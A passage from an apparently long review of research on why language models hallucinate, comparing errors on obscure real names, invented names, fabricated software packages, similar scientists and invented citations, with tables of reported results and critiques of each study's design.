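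The scoring makes this result harder to get. Every specific answer about an invented painting is wrong, but a model will sometimes be right about an obscure real one, if only because so many paintings are oil on canvas. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions about invented items, making 40 errors. If it gets 10 answers right about real items, it must answer more than 50 questions about them to make more errors. The models still made more errors on real items because they answered more of those questions.

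With only 50 questions in each group, though, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points for a single model in a single field could be due to chance. In the worked model of errors against exposure, a language model that already answers half of all questions about unseen names has only a slight peak, which a test of this size would probably miss. The test can only detect the effect in models that abstain on most invented names.

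### Other explanations for the gap

Fan and colleagues inferred exposure from citations and local exhibition rather than measuring it. They note that what counts as niche depends on each model's training data. A paper with 45 citations may appear in dozens of reference lists, but Zhong and colleagues found that papers with fewer than five citations hardly appeared in two open collections of training text. One of the real papers in the experiment, on people who donated plasma after recovering from COVID-19, had six citations.

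If the real names are obscure enough, they are effectively as new to the model as the invented ones. This may have happened when Brzezinka asked Gemma-4-12B about Polish athletes, since the model declined to answer about as often for obscure athletes as for invented ones.

The familiarity explanation predicts that a model will make most of its errors on real items that appeared in its training data. Researchers could check this by asking an OLMo model the same questions and counting how often each title occurs in its published training text.

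Invented titles may also sound invented. One invented artwork is "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, while one of the real artworks is "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar. Bang and colleagues found that models often recognised that things they had made up themselves did not exist. To reduce this problem in their own tests, the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them. If the models in the art and research experiment abstained because a title sounded made up, the gap would show that they can spot fakes rather than that familiarity weakens abstention.

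The questions may not have matched as closely as the shared templates imply. The published examples ask for the dimensions of "Surface 6" and which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", and neither question is among the templates. Both examples also name the artist, so a model might recognise Karmakar, a real Indian painter, without having encountered the painting. If it then answered wrongly, the partly familiar name would be the artist's rather than the painting's.

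Fan and colleagues' explanation is even harder to test with this design. They propose that traces of a niche item put a model in a "dangerous middle zone", and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* presents this as the reason for the result. But an experiment that compares only obscure and invented items can't show whether the obscure ones fall in the middle. Models surely make fewer errors about the *Mona Lisa* than about "Surface 6", so if the finding holds, errors probably peak somewhere between invented and famous items. Finding the peak would require testing several levels of obscurity, with a measure of exposure for each.

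### Reasoning before answering

Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and on. It abstained significantly more with reasoning on, especially on the obscure real items, which presumably narrowed the gap between those and the invented ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to abstain less when it reasoned.

The GPT-5.2 result makes sense if the model recognises a name while reading it. A model that answers at once may act on that recognition alone, whereas one that reasons first can try to recall the paper's authors and notice that it can't do so reliably. The DeepSeek result shows that reasoning first doesn't always help. A model could also reason its way to a plausible guess.

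Fan and colleagues suggest that "effective thinking" makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. In their main benchmark, reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek's was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. But they have no measure of effective thinking apart from these results, so their suggestion mostly restates the difference between the two model families.

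### Invented names made from real ones

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on two kinds of invented name. They made the first kind by recombining words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica", supposedly an animal, and checked databases to make sure the new names didn't exist. For the second kind, they used language models to generate businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and searched the web to rule out real ones. They asked the models for information about 8,000 recombined names and 1,950 generated ones, and counted how often a model responded as if the thing existed.

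On average, the models accepted 58% of the recombined names and 24% of the thought-up ones, and all 13 models accepted more of the recombined names. The written discussion reverses this difference at one point, which contradicts the figures.

The same models also answered 5,000 short questions about real subjects with good Wikipedia pages, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". A model has probably read about most of these subjects, so when it can't answer, it usually faces a partly familiar name. Bang and colleagues report how often each model refused, erred and answered correctly, which makes it possible to compare its errors on real subjects with its acceptance of invented names:

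| Model | Wrong on real subjects, share of all questions | Wrong on real subjects, share of questions not answered correctly | Accepts thought-up names | Accepts recombined names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 91% | 19% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24% | 30% | 13% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12% | 17% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 67% | 15% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55% | 74% | 21% | 61% |
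| Qwen 2.5 14B | 66% | 80% | 11% | 48% |
| Mistral Nemo | 75% | 99% | 76% | 91% |

Eleven of the 13 models had a higher error rate, as a share of all questions asked, on real subjects than on thought-up names. The other two, both Mistral models, accepted more than three-quarters of the thought-up names. However, nine models made clearly more errors on recombined names than on real subjects, two did about equally badly on both, and only the two Qwen models did clearly worse on real subjects.

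Leaving out the questions that a model answered correctly raises its error rate on real subjects. All 13 models then have a higher error rate on real subjects than on thought-up names, and seven also have a higher rate on real subjects than on recombined names. So whether a model errs more on partly familiar names than on unseen ones depends in part on how the tester invents the unseen names.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the questions differ as well as the names. The Wikipedia questions ask for one specific fact, which shows what kind of answer is expected. The questions about invented names are open requests, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?", which give the model less to base a guess on. The art and research experiment matched its questions much more closely, but had only 200 usable ones.

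### Why resemblance matters

The parts of a recombined name appear in the training text even though the full name does not. Many real species, for instance, have "lusitanica" in their names. These parts might make the full name seem familiar to the model, in which case the errors would still fit the familiarity explanation. Counting how often the full name occurs in training would then understate its familiarity.

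Alternatively, a model may fully register that a name is new and still infer an answer from its parts. One of the Claude models described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico. Some real plants with the same second name grow there, such as the cactus *Echinocereus brandegeei*, so the answer is a reasonable guess from the name alone. Gemma 2's unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", so at least some near copies of real names register as unknown. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the known-entity features on the recombined names that a model accepts and on those it rejects.

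Recombined and thought-up names also come from different subject areas, which could account for some of the difference. A model may be more likely to accept an unfamiliar beetle name than an unfamiliar bookshop name, because there are so many beetle species. The Gemma models refused all questions about both invented and real medicines, so these refusals reflect caution about medical topics rather than detection of unknown names.

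The models also accepted some names without making confident errors. After describing "Koponeniella brandegeei", Claude added that this was about all it could confidently say. Bang and colleagues counted the reply as an acceptance and note that the Claude models often expressed uncertainty this way.

The same study grouped the locations of its invented businesses and events by how often the place names occur in books. This might have shown whether errors peak at medium familiarity, but the paper contradicts itself. It reports that models accepted the fewest names in places of medium frequency, then explains why they hallucinated more there. Even without the contradiction, the frequency of a place name such as Hong Kong would not measure how familiar a bookshop there is.

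Some models rarely hallucinate about invented species names. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, gives results for 57 models on 200 such names. The leading models produced moderate or extensive hallucinations for fewer than 1% of the names, and the weakest for about 65%. The study did not include obscure real species. But if a model that invents almost nothing about invented names made errors about even a few per cent of obscure real ones, that would confirm the familiarity explanation's main prediction.

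### Software that does not exist

Invented names can produce very high error rates when they fit a familiar pattern. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 openly released models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Many of these named software that doesn't exist. Across all the models, the rate of fabrication depended strongly on the kind of software:

| What the request named | Responses with fabrication |
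|---|---|
| Invented JavaScript package | 94% |
| Invented Rust package | 87% |
| Invented C header file | 76% |
| Invented Go module | 63% |
| Invented Python package | 63% |
| Invented Java interface | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |

One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented JavaScript package for loading settings from a file, and 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, example code and security advice. It also listed options called "path", "encoding" and "debug", which are real options of dotenv, a popular package that does the same job. The model appears to have applied what it knew about dotenv to an invented name that contains "dotenv".

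A misspelled name resembles a real one even more closely, yet it rarely led to fabrication. The model can work out which package the user meant, and Dasu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fixed the name. Resemblance therefore helps when it leads the model to the right package, but misleads the model when an invented name looks related to a real one.

Larger models did only slightly better. For invented JavaScript and Rust packages, the fabrication rate fell from 100% in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 85% in those with 80 billion or more. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest at 671 billion, fabricated on all 22 such requests. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, which also included DeepSeek-V3.2, models tended to abstain on invented artworks and papers. The type of request may explain much of this difference. A user who says they need a package for a job implies that it exists,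 and its name often describes what it does, so a model can write plausible code without remembering anything about the package.

The wording of the request also matters. Requests for an example for internal documentation led to ungrounded code 64% of the time, compared with 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Differences in wording could therefore distort comparisons of error rates on real and invented names, including the calculation from Bang and colleagues' figures, which uses differently worded questions.

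Dasu and colleagues recorded how the models hedged, which most of these studies did not. About 66% of hallucinated responses were confident fabrications with no caveat, counting responses to every kind of impossible request and a few failures on solvable ones. In another 19%, the model warned that the software might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. These shares are approximate, because the automated judge and the human labels agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases compared.

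The study had no group of obscure real packages, so it can't show whether those would lead to more or fewer errors. Its 91 solvable requests replaced the impossible element with something real, such as an existing package, and the models answered 95% of them correctly. A few of the failures were errors about real names. In one, a model used the real package jose but invented a method for it.

### Models that always answer

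A model that never abstains will do worse on invented names than on real ones. This isn't evidence against the familiarity explanation, because the model has no abstention for familiarity to weaken. Mistral Nemo comes close to this case. It refused only 1% of the Wikipedia questions and accepted most of the invented names, so it made slightly more errors on invented names than on real subjects. The Bielik models are an even clearer example.

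A low refusal rate on real names isn't enough to identify such a model, though. GPT-4o refused only 4% of the Wikipedia questions but rejected 81% of the invented names. The familiarity explanation predicts this pattern for a model that has learned to abstain but rarely does so when it recognises the subject. The pattern would also appear if GPT-4o were more likely to decline an open request than a specific question.

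Averaging results across many models can hide these differences. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. Each prompt contained the name, a short context such as a person's job and field, and an instruction to reply "unknown" if the model didn't recognise the entity. A separate model judged whether the answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the context. An entity's score, called NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that passed.

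Li and Shi included 45 invented entities as controls. Models scored at most 0.02 on invented people and tools, and 0.06 on invented papers, whose descriptive titles allow some correct guesses. These low scores show that the judge rarely gives credit for made-up answers. A refusal and a false biography both score zero, so the scores don't measure how often the models declined to answer. Li and Shi say that some models in the panel never refuse and confidently fabricate, while others reply "unknown".

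The same problem affects Li and Shi's results for 80 people listed as authors of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model. Their names may be the best natural examples of partly familiar names in any of these studies. Many appear in public mainly within that long list, so a model could have seen a name without learning much about its owner. Their average score was 0.09, compared with 0.40 for working researchers. Li and Shi conclude that the models withheld recognition rather than making up a biography, but the score alone can't show this.

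Their data could answer this question, because they kept the text of every response and a refusal rate for each entity. For each model that sometimes declines, one could compare how often it replied "unknown" for the system-card authors and for the invented people. If it replied "unknown" less often for the authors and gave more false biographies of them, this would be evidence from real names for the familiarity explanation. The data include few invented people, so adding more would make the comparison more precise.

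Li and Shi do report refusals for 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, which they sorted by how many people viewed each event's Wikipedia page in its first year:

| News events | Recognised | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed tenth | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| Most viewed tenth | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Refusals became rarer as events became better known, mostly because the models recognised more of the events. Of the responses that showed no recognition, about 31% were refusals for the least viewed events and roughly 20% for the most viewed. The second figure is very rough because it comes from only 5% of the responses. The familiarity explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is too uncertain to be strong evidence. The "neither" column includes vague or hedged replies as well as false ones, so 27% is an upper limit on confabulation about the least viewed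 events.

Li and Shi also asked models which of two entities they recognised better. A model's choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel knew the entities, but at about 0 with its own record on the entities it knew. The models almost never chose an invented entity over one they knew. Their reported recognition therefore seems to follow general fame, which would make it a poor guide to whether they have the facts about a particular name.

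### How the studies compare

The evidence suggests that models that sometimes abstain give more wrong answers about partly familiar names than about invented names that resemble nothing in particular. This pattern doesn't extend to invented names built from real ones, which can draw more errors than real names do. None of the comparisons between real and invented names measured how confident the models were in their wrong answers, only whether they answered. In the table, the results from Bang and colleagues show errors as a share of all questions asked.

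| Study | Names compared | Measure of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Obscure real and invented artworks and papers | Local exhibition; fewer than 50 citations | More errors on obscure real items |
| Bang and colleagues, thought-up names | Real Wikipedia subjects and invented businesses, events and products | Presence in Wikipedia | More errors on real subjects in 11 of 13 models |
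| Bang and colleagues, recombined names | Real Wikipedia subjects and invented species and medicines | Presence in Wikipedia | Clearly more errors on invented names in 9 of 13 models |
| Brzezinka, Gemma-4-12B | Obscure real and invented Polish athletes | Fame | No clear difference in refusals |
| Li and Shi | Real entities of varying fame and 45 invented ones | Page views, for news events only | Score does not separate errors from refusals |
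| Dasu and colleagues | Invented software and misspelled names of real packages | None | Far more fabrication for most kinds of invented software |
| Helmholtz HZI | Invented species only | None | From under 1% to about 65% hallucination, depending on the model |

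## Surveys of errors from obscure to famous names

To measure how a model's errors change as names become better known, researchers ask it the same few questions about thousands of real subjects and sort the answers by the subjects' popularity. Tests with invented names can't show this change because they only cover names the model has never seen. An early example of such a survey is PopQA, which Alex Mallen and colleagues released in 2023. It pairs questions about Wikidata entities with the Wikipedia page views of each subject, and Mallen's team found that models were more accurate about more popular subjects.

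A name's popularity alone doesn't show where a wrong answer came from. When a model gets a famous person's birthplace wrong, it may be using something it has linked to the name, whereas for an obscure person it has little to use beyond the wording of the question.

### Errors that depend on the name

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to count these two kinds of error. They took people from Wikidata and had the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B complete sentences about each person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Then they ran each sentence again while blocking attention to the person's name, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

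JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Here pᵢ is the probability of word-piece i when the model can attend to the name, and qᵢ is its probability when it can't. The divergence is 0 if the name makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of predictions have nothing in common.

The team called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination if it was not. One of their examples of an associated hallucination is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. An example of an unassociated hallucination is a guess that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

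| Model | Correct | Associated | Unassociated | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 | 14% |

Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three groups by page views. For LLaMA, the least and most popular groups differed greatly:

| Group | Correct | Associated | Unassociated | Associated share of errors |
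|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

LLaMA made half as many errors about the most popular people, but far more of those errors depended on the name. The rate of these associated errors may be even higher in the middle group. If the three groups are equal in size, the overall counts imply a rate of about 19% there. It would be below 14% only if the least popular group contained less than about a fifth of the questions. A peak in the middle would make sense if a model links various things to a name before it learns the fact in question.

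### Associated errors and recognised names

These were base models completing sentences that called for a name or a date. They had not been trained to decline, so the 16% describes the errors of a model that always answers.

Associated errors can also involve well-known names, and errors about partly familiar names can be unassociated. A model may have Obama's birthplace stored and still answer Chicago because that link is stronger. It may also recognise a person, have nothing stored about their father, and give a common man's name, which would count as an unassociated error even though the person's name is familiar. In the most popular group, 71% of errors were unassociated, and LLaMA presumably recognised many of those people.

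The share of errors that involve a recognised name could therefore be well above 16%. If the three groups are equal in size, and LLaMA recognises everyone in the most popular group and nobody in the least popular one, recognised names would account for roughly 22% to 56% of its errors, depending on how many people in the middle group it recognises.

The threshold may also make the count of associated errors too low. It is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it. If half of them do, and associated errors are spread in the same way, the true number of associated errors would be about twice the count, or roughly a third of all errors.

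A bias in the other direction is also possible. A model can infer from the spelling of "Giovanni Rossi" that his father probably had an Italian name, even if this particular Rossi never appeared in its training data. Blocking attention to the name would change that prediction, so if the prediction were wrong, it might count as an associated error. However, only 1% of the answers about the least popular people were associated errors, so spelling probably accounts for few associated errors.

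### Detecting the errors

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether various signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal state where the answer begins | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
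| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's results were similar. Comparing five sampled answers to the same question also detected LLaMA's associated errors less reliably than its unassociated ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.84 respectively.

LLaMA gave its associated errors about as much probability as its correct answers, and usually gave its unassociated errors much less. Associated errors could therefore make up far more than 16% of its high-probability errors. Most of the comparisons between real and invented names did not measure such confident errors.

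LLaMA's internal state at the name shows a similar pattern. On average, it was almost the same size for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. This suggests that LLaMA recognised the names in associated errors about as strongly as the names in questions it answered correctly. If so, a detector based on how well the model knows the name will miss associated errors.

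Part of the difficulty comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. By definition, associated errors depend on the name as strongly as a typical correct answer does, so attention to the name could hardly distinguish the two well. The team acknowledges this for attention and cites the other internal measurements as independent support, but those measurements probably vary somewhat with attention, so they are only partly independent.

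### Teaching the model to decline

The team next fine-tuned LLaMA to decline some questions. In one run, they trained it to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and to give its original replies to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The resulting model declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before.

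The last two figures are practically equal, given that each comes from only 200 questions. When LLaMA had linked something to the name, whether it declined was almost unrelated to whether its answer was right. This is close to what the familiarity explanation predicts, but the researchers trained LLaMA to abstain using a small fine-tuning set, and a model might abstain more selectively after a developer's full training.

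A second run used associated errors as the examples to decline, but it worked poorly. The model declined 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

Such training could change the mix of errors. If a model achieved the better rate from each run, declining 33% of the 1,406 associated errors would leave about 942, and declining 82% of the 7,381 unassociated ones would leave about 1,329. The associated share of errors would rise from 16% to 41%.

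No actual model had both rates. With the rates from the first run alone, 1,012 associated and 1,329 unassociated errors would remain, so 43% of the remaining errors would be associated. The model would also decline about 1,034 questions that it used to answer correctly. With the rates from the second run, most unassociated errors would remain, and 14% of the remaining errors would be associated.

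The first run's rates would also nearly remove the difference between obscure and famous people, if they applied equally to all levels of popularity:

| Group | Errors before training | Errors after training | Associated share of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 95% | 18% | 4% |
| Most popular | 48% | 16% | 62% |

If the groups were equal in size, the middle group would have the highest error rate after training, about 23%. The familiarity explanation predicts a similar peak, but the calculation depends on the assumed group sizes and on refusal rates that probably vary with popularity. Cheang and colleagues also point out that associated errors would matter more if people mostly ask about well-known subjects.

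### Famous subjects and famous answers

The name in a wrong answer can be familiar, just as the name in the question can. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied which name's familiarity affects a model's confidence more. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They left three models out of the basketball analysis because those models were so rarely right. They measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the word-pieces of its answer.

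For each wrong answer, the team recorded the sitelinks of the subject, the sitelinks of the answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and each measure, holding the other two constant. The ranges below cover the models tested:

| Questions | Fame of the subject | Fame of the wrong answer | Articles mentioning both |
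|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Song performers | −0.01 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Players' birthplaces | 0.16 to 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

For films and songs, the models were more confident in a wrong answer when that answer often appeared alongside the film or song and, in most cases, when the answer was itself famous. The fame of the film or song hardly mattered. A model might, for example, name a film's producer as its director. Like the associated errors in LLaMA, this error comes from a link between the two names.

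The basketball questions are the exception. Few Wikipedia articles mention both a player and a particular city, so joint mentions could hardly affect confidence, and the player's fame was the best of three weak predictors. Here the models were slightly more confident in a wrong answer when the player was better known, as one would expect if recognising the name alone raises confidence.

The method may understate the effect of the subject's fame. A famous film appears in more articles alongside almost everyone connected with it, so holding the number of those articles constant removes part of fame's effect. The study also compares only names that have Wikipedia pages and includes no invented subjects, so it provides little evidence on whether a model becomes more confident when it first starts to recognise a name.

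Ni and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to be more famous than the right ones. Across the five models other than ChatGPT, this was true of 48% to 64% of wrong directors, 44% to 60% of wrong performers and 69% to 79% of wrong birthplaces. If a model chose wrong answers without regard to fame, the figure would be about 50%, so the evidence from films and songs is weak. ChatGPT's wrong directors were typically much more obscure than the right ones, with a median of 5 sitelinks against 21.

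When ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace for a player, it tended to name a well-known city. Its wrong answers had a median of 186 sitelinks, compared with 75 for the players' real birthplaces, and it often repeated the same few cities. A big city is a reasonable guess for any player, whether or not the model recognises the name, so a model can make a confident error about an unfamiliar subject because the answer itself is familiar.

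Two of the study's accuracy results seem to conflict. When Ni and colleagues held the number of shared articles constant, the models were more accurate about more famous films and songs. But when they grouped questions by the number of shared articles, the models were more accurate on questions with more shared articles relative to the subject's fame. The second result would suggest that mentions of a name that leave out the fact do not help the model, or even make it less accurate. The groups may have been too broad to show this, because questions with more shared articles within a group would also have had a higher ratio of shared articles to fame.

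### Familiar options in multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice test lets researchers change how famous the wrong answers are without changing the question. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with questions from four existing sets. They had GPT-4o propose wrong answers, measured each one's popularity by Wikipedia page views, and built several versions of every question, including one in which all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer.

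For that version, they report a correlation of −0.89 between choosing correctly and the popularity of the chosen option. They also report that when models had known the answer without seeing any options, 99.8% of their wrong choices were more popular than the right one. Both figures largely result from the design. If every wrong option is more popular than the right one, any error, even a random one, selects a more popular option.

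Accuracy across the versions is better evidence. These are results on one of the four sets, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts:

| Model | Wrong options picked at random | All wrong options more popular | All wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
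| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The four smaller models were no less accurate when the wrong options were more popular. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names can be easier to rule out because they have little to do with the question. The two larger models scored about 9 percentage points lower when the wrong options were more popular than the right answer, compared with when they were less popular. This effect is real, but much smaller than you would expect from a correlation of −0.89.

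Three of the four smaller models lost 4 to 6 points, and Gemma lost 3, when the wrong options were one very popular name and two moderately popular ones. The attraction of a familiar answer may therefore depend on how much it stands out from the alternatives.

In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", which is the nearest the study comes to testing abstention. The models chose it only 11% of the time. They chose the most popular of the three names 34% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 30% expected if they had spread their wrong answers evenly. Accuracy varied widely between models, and on MuSiQue DeepSeek-V2-Lite was right 69% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 3%.

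### Similar scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models confuse people because one of them is more famous. Their Scientist QA dataset contains 2,925 questions, each about two scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. For example, a question might describe a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and belonged to the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein.

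The team tested four models, each with two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its error rate may be misleadingly low. When the team supplied profiles of both scientists, no error rate exceeded 3.4%, so the models could compare two people when they did not have to recall the facts.

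Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a bias towards famous names would produce. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning erred on 8% of those questions and 14% of the rest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning erred on 17% and 34%. All eight settings showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that raw fame does not explain the errors and attribute them to links between a person and a particular institution, award or field.

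Fame might help because a model is more likely to recall facts about a famous scientist than about an obscure one. To reject Einstein, for example, it must recall that he won the Nobel Prize. The result therefore counts against a general pull towards famous names, but it is compatible with more errors on names that a model only partly knows.

In many of these errors, however, the models apparently had the facts and failed to use them. For every question, the team separately asked whether each scientist had the decisive attribute, such as a Nobel Prize. Depending on the setting, the models had answered both of these yes-or-no questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where they then chose the wrong scientist, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. A model could get both right a quarter of the time by guessing, but even so, many of the errors seem to be about familiar names rather than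 partly familiar ones.

### Competing associations

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a follow-up to Scientist QA, tested directly whether exposure to an association can shift a model's answers. They invented 50 pairs of people, each pair sharing four facts and differing in one. They then trained three models further, varying how much more often one of the shared facts appeared with one person than with the other.

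The fact was equally true of both people, but the models came to favour the person it had appeared with more often. This preference, measured as a difference in log-probability, grew with the imbalance in all three models. Between no imbalance and the greatest, it rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from near 0 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3. True statements can therefore make a model more likely to answer wrongly if they mention one person much more often than another.

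This is stronger evidence than a correlation with page views, because the researchers controlled the exposure. But they varied how often a name appeared with a fact, and testing the familiarity explanation would require varying how often it appeared without one. The models also had to choose between two people and could not abstain.

Tong and colleagues then sorted errors by their apparent cause, using follow-up questions and repeated answers. The table compares Scientist QA with TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions:

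| Apparent cause | Scientist QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | 43% | 37% |
| The model has learned something false | 5% | 48% |
| The model has the knowledge, but another association wins | 35% | 11% |
| The model's answer is unstable | 15% | 2% |

The team warns that the sorting rules differ between test sets, so these percentages don't estimate how common each cause is. Scientist QA's questions are also designed to set associations against each other, which presumably explains much of the 35%. Neither that figure nor the 16% from LLaMA's sentences about relatives and birthdays can simply be applied to other sets of questions.

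### Repeated and confident answers

In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) compared popular and rare names by two aspects of a model's confidence: how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, and how much probability it assigns to that answer. Chauhan calls an error "entrenched" if both are high and "confabulation" if both are low. This narrow use of "confabulation" excludes confident errors.

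The study used 500 PopQA questions and three models. It counted names with at least 10,000 monthly page views as popular and names with at most 100 as rare:

| Model | Popular names, both high | Rare names, both high | Rare names, both low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 30% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 31% | 38% |

The percentages seem to include correct answers, which should be confident and stable, and models answer more questions about popular names correctly. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that wrong answers about famous names are mostly confident and stable. There were also only 45 popular names, and for GPT-4o and Gemini, the results for these names did not differ clearly from those for names of medium popularity.

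For the rare names, which few people look up, around 30% of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini were both stable and probable. Chauhan suggests that a model may fall back on the most common answer to a type of question, such as "politician" when asked for an occupation. That answer will sometimes be right. When it is wrong, the model makes a confident error that comes from the form of the question, as ChatGPT did when it gave big cities for basketball players. High confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that a model recognised the name.

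### Familiar conditions and arbitrary codes

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, the study in which a medical concept's frequency barely predicted invented codes, also examined how common the wording in the patient's record was. The models were about as likely to invent a code for a one-off abbreviation or misspelling as for a very common phrase (correlation −0.006).

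The study didn't compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones, so this result doesn't show that familiarity has no effect. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were surely trained on a great deal of text about most of the conditions that doctors mention in hospital records, but they often lack the SNOMED CT number for each. Nearly every question was therefore about a partly familiar name, and more familiarity might not matter much.

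The study also counts a code as invented if it is missing from the American edition of March 2025. Some of these codes were valid in an earlier edition or in another country's edition, so the models may have reproduced them from their training text.

The frequency analysis found near-zero correlations, but it covered only codes that do not exist, which are a minority of the wrong codes. When the researchers marked the exact phrases to be coded, 14% to 19% of the models' codes did not exist, and by subtraction another 41% to 56% were real codes for the wrong concept. The models may well have chosen wrong but real codes more often for rare conditions than for common ones.

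## Invented citations

When people ask a chatbot for references, some of the papers it lists may not exist. References are prone to this because their parts, such as surnames, journal names and the vocabulary of a field, are common in a model's training data, while the pairing of one author with one title may appear in only a few reference lists. A model can therefore write each part convincingly without having learned which parts belong together.

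*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. GPT-4.1 recommended a 2010 paper called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". No such paper exists, but the journal, the start of the title and some of the author names come from real publications.

Most requests for references name only a topic and leave the model to supply the authors and titles. The familiarity explanation doesn't apply directly to these requests, because they contain no name for the model to recognise. It could still apply partway through a reference. Once a model has written a title it recognises, it has to name the authors, much as if someone had asked who wrote that paper. The main studies of invented references examine only what models write, so they can't show whether this happens.

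### Four kinds of error

Some wrong references have made-up titles and authors, while others credit a real researcher with a paper they never wrote. Nature (2026) describes a reference that credited the researcher Guillaume Cabanac with an article in *Nature*. The title resembled that of a preprint he posted in 2021 and never formally published.

A model can also pair a real title with the wrong authors. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 credited "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive" to five people, none of whom wrote it. Claude's false answer about Andrej Karpathy was the same kind of error. Finally, a reference can be correct in every detail but not support the claim attached to it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although its makers chose questions whose answers should not change.

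A partly familiar name could be involved in all of these cases except the first. The partly familiar item would be the researcher in Cabanac's case, the title in the self-supervised learning case, and the whole paper in the SimpleQA case.

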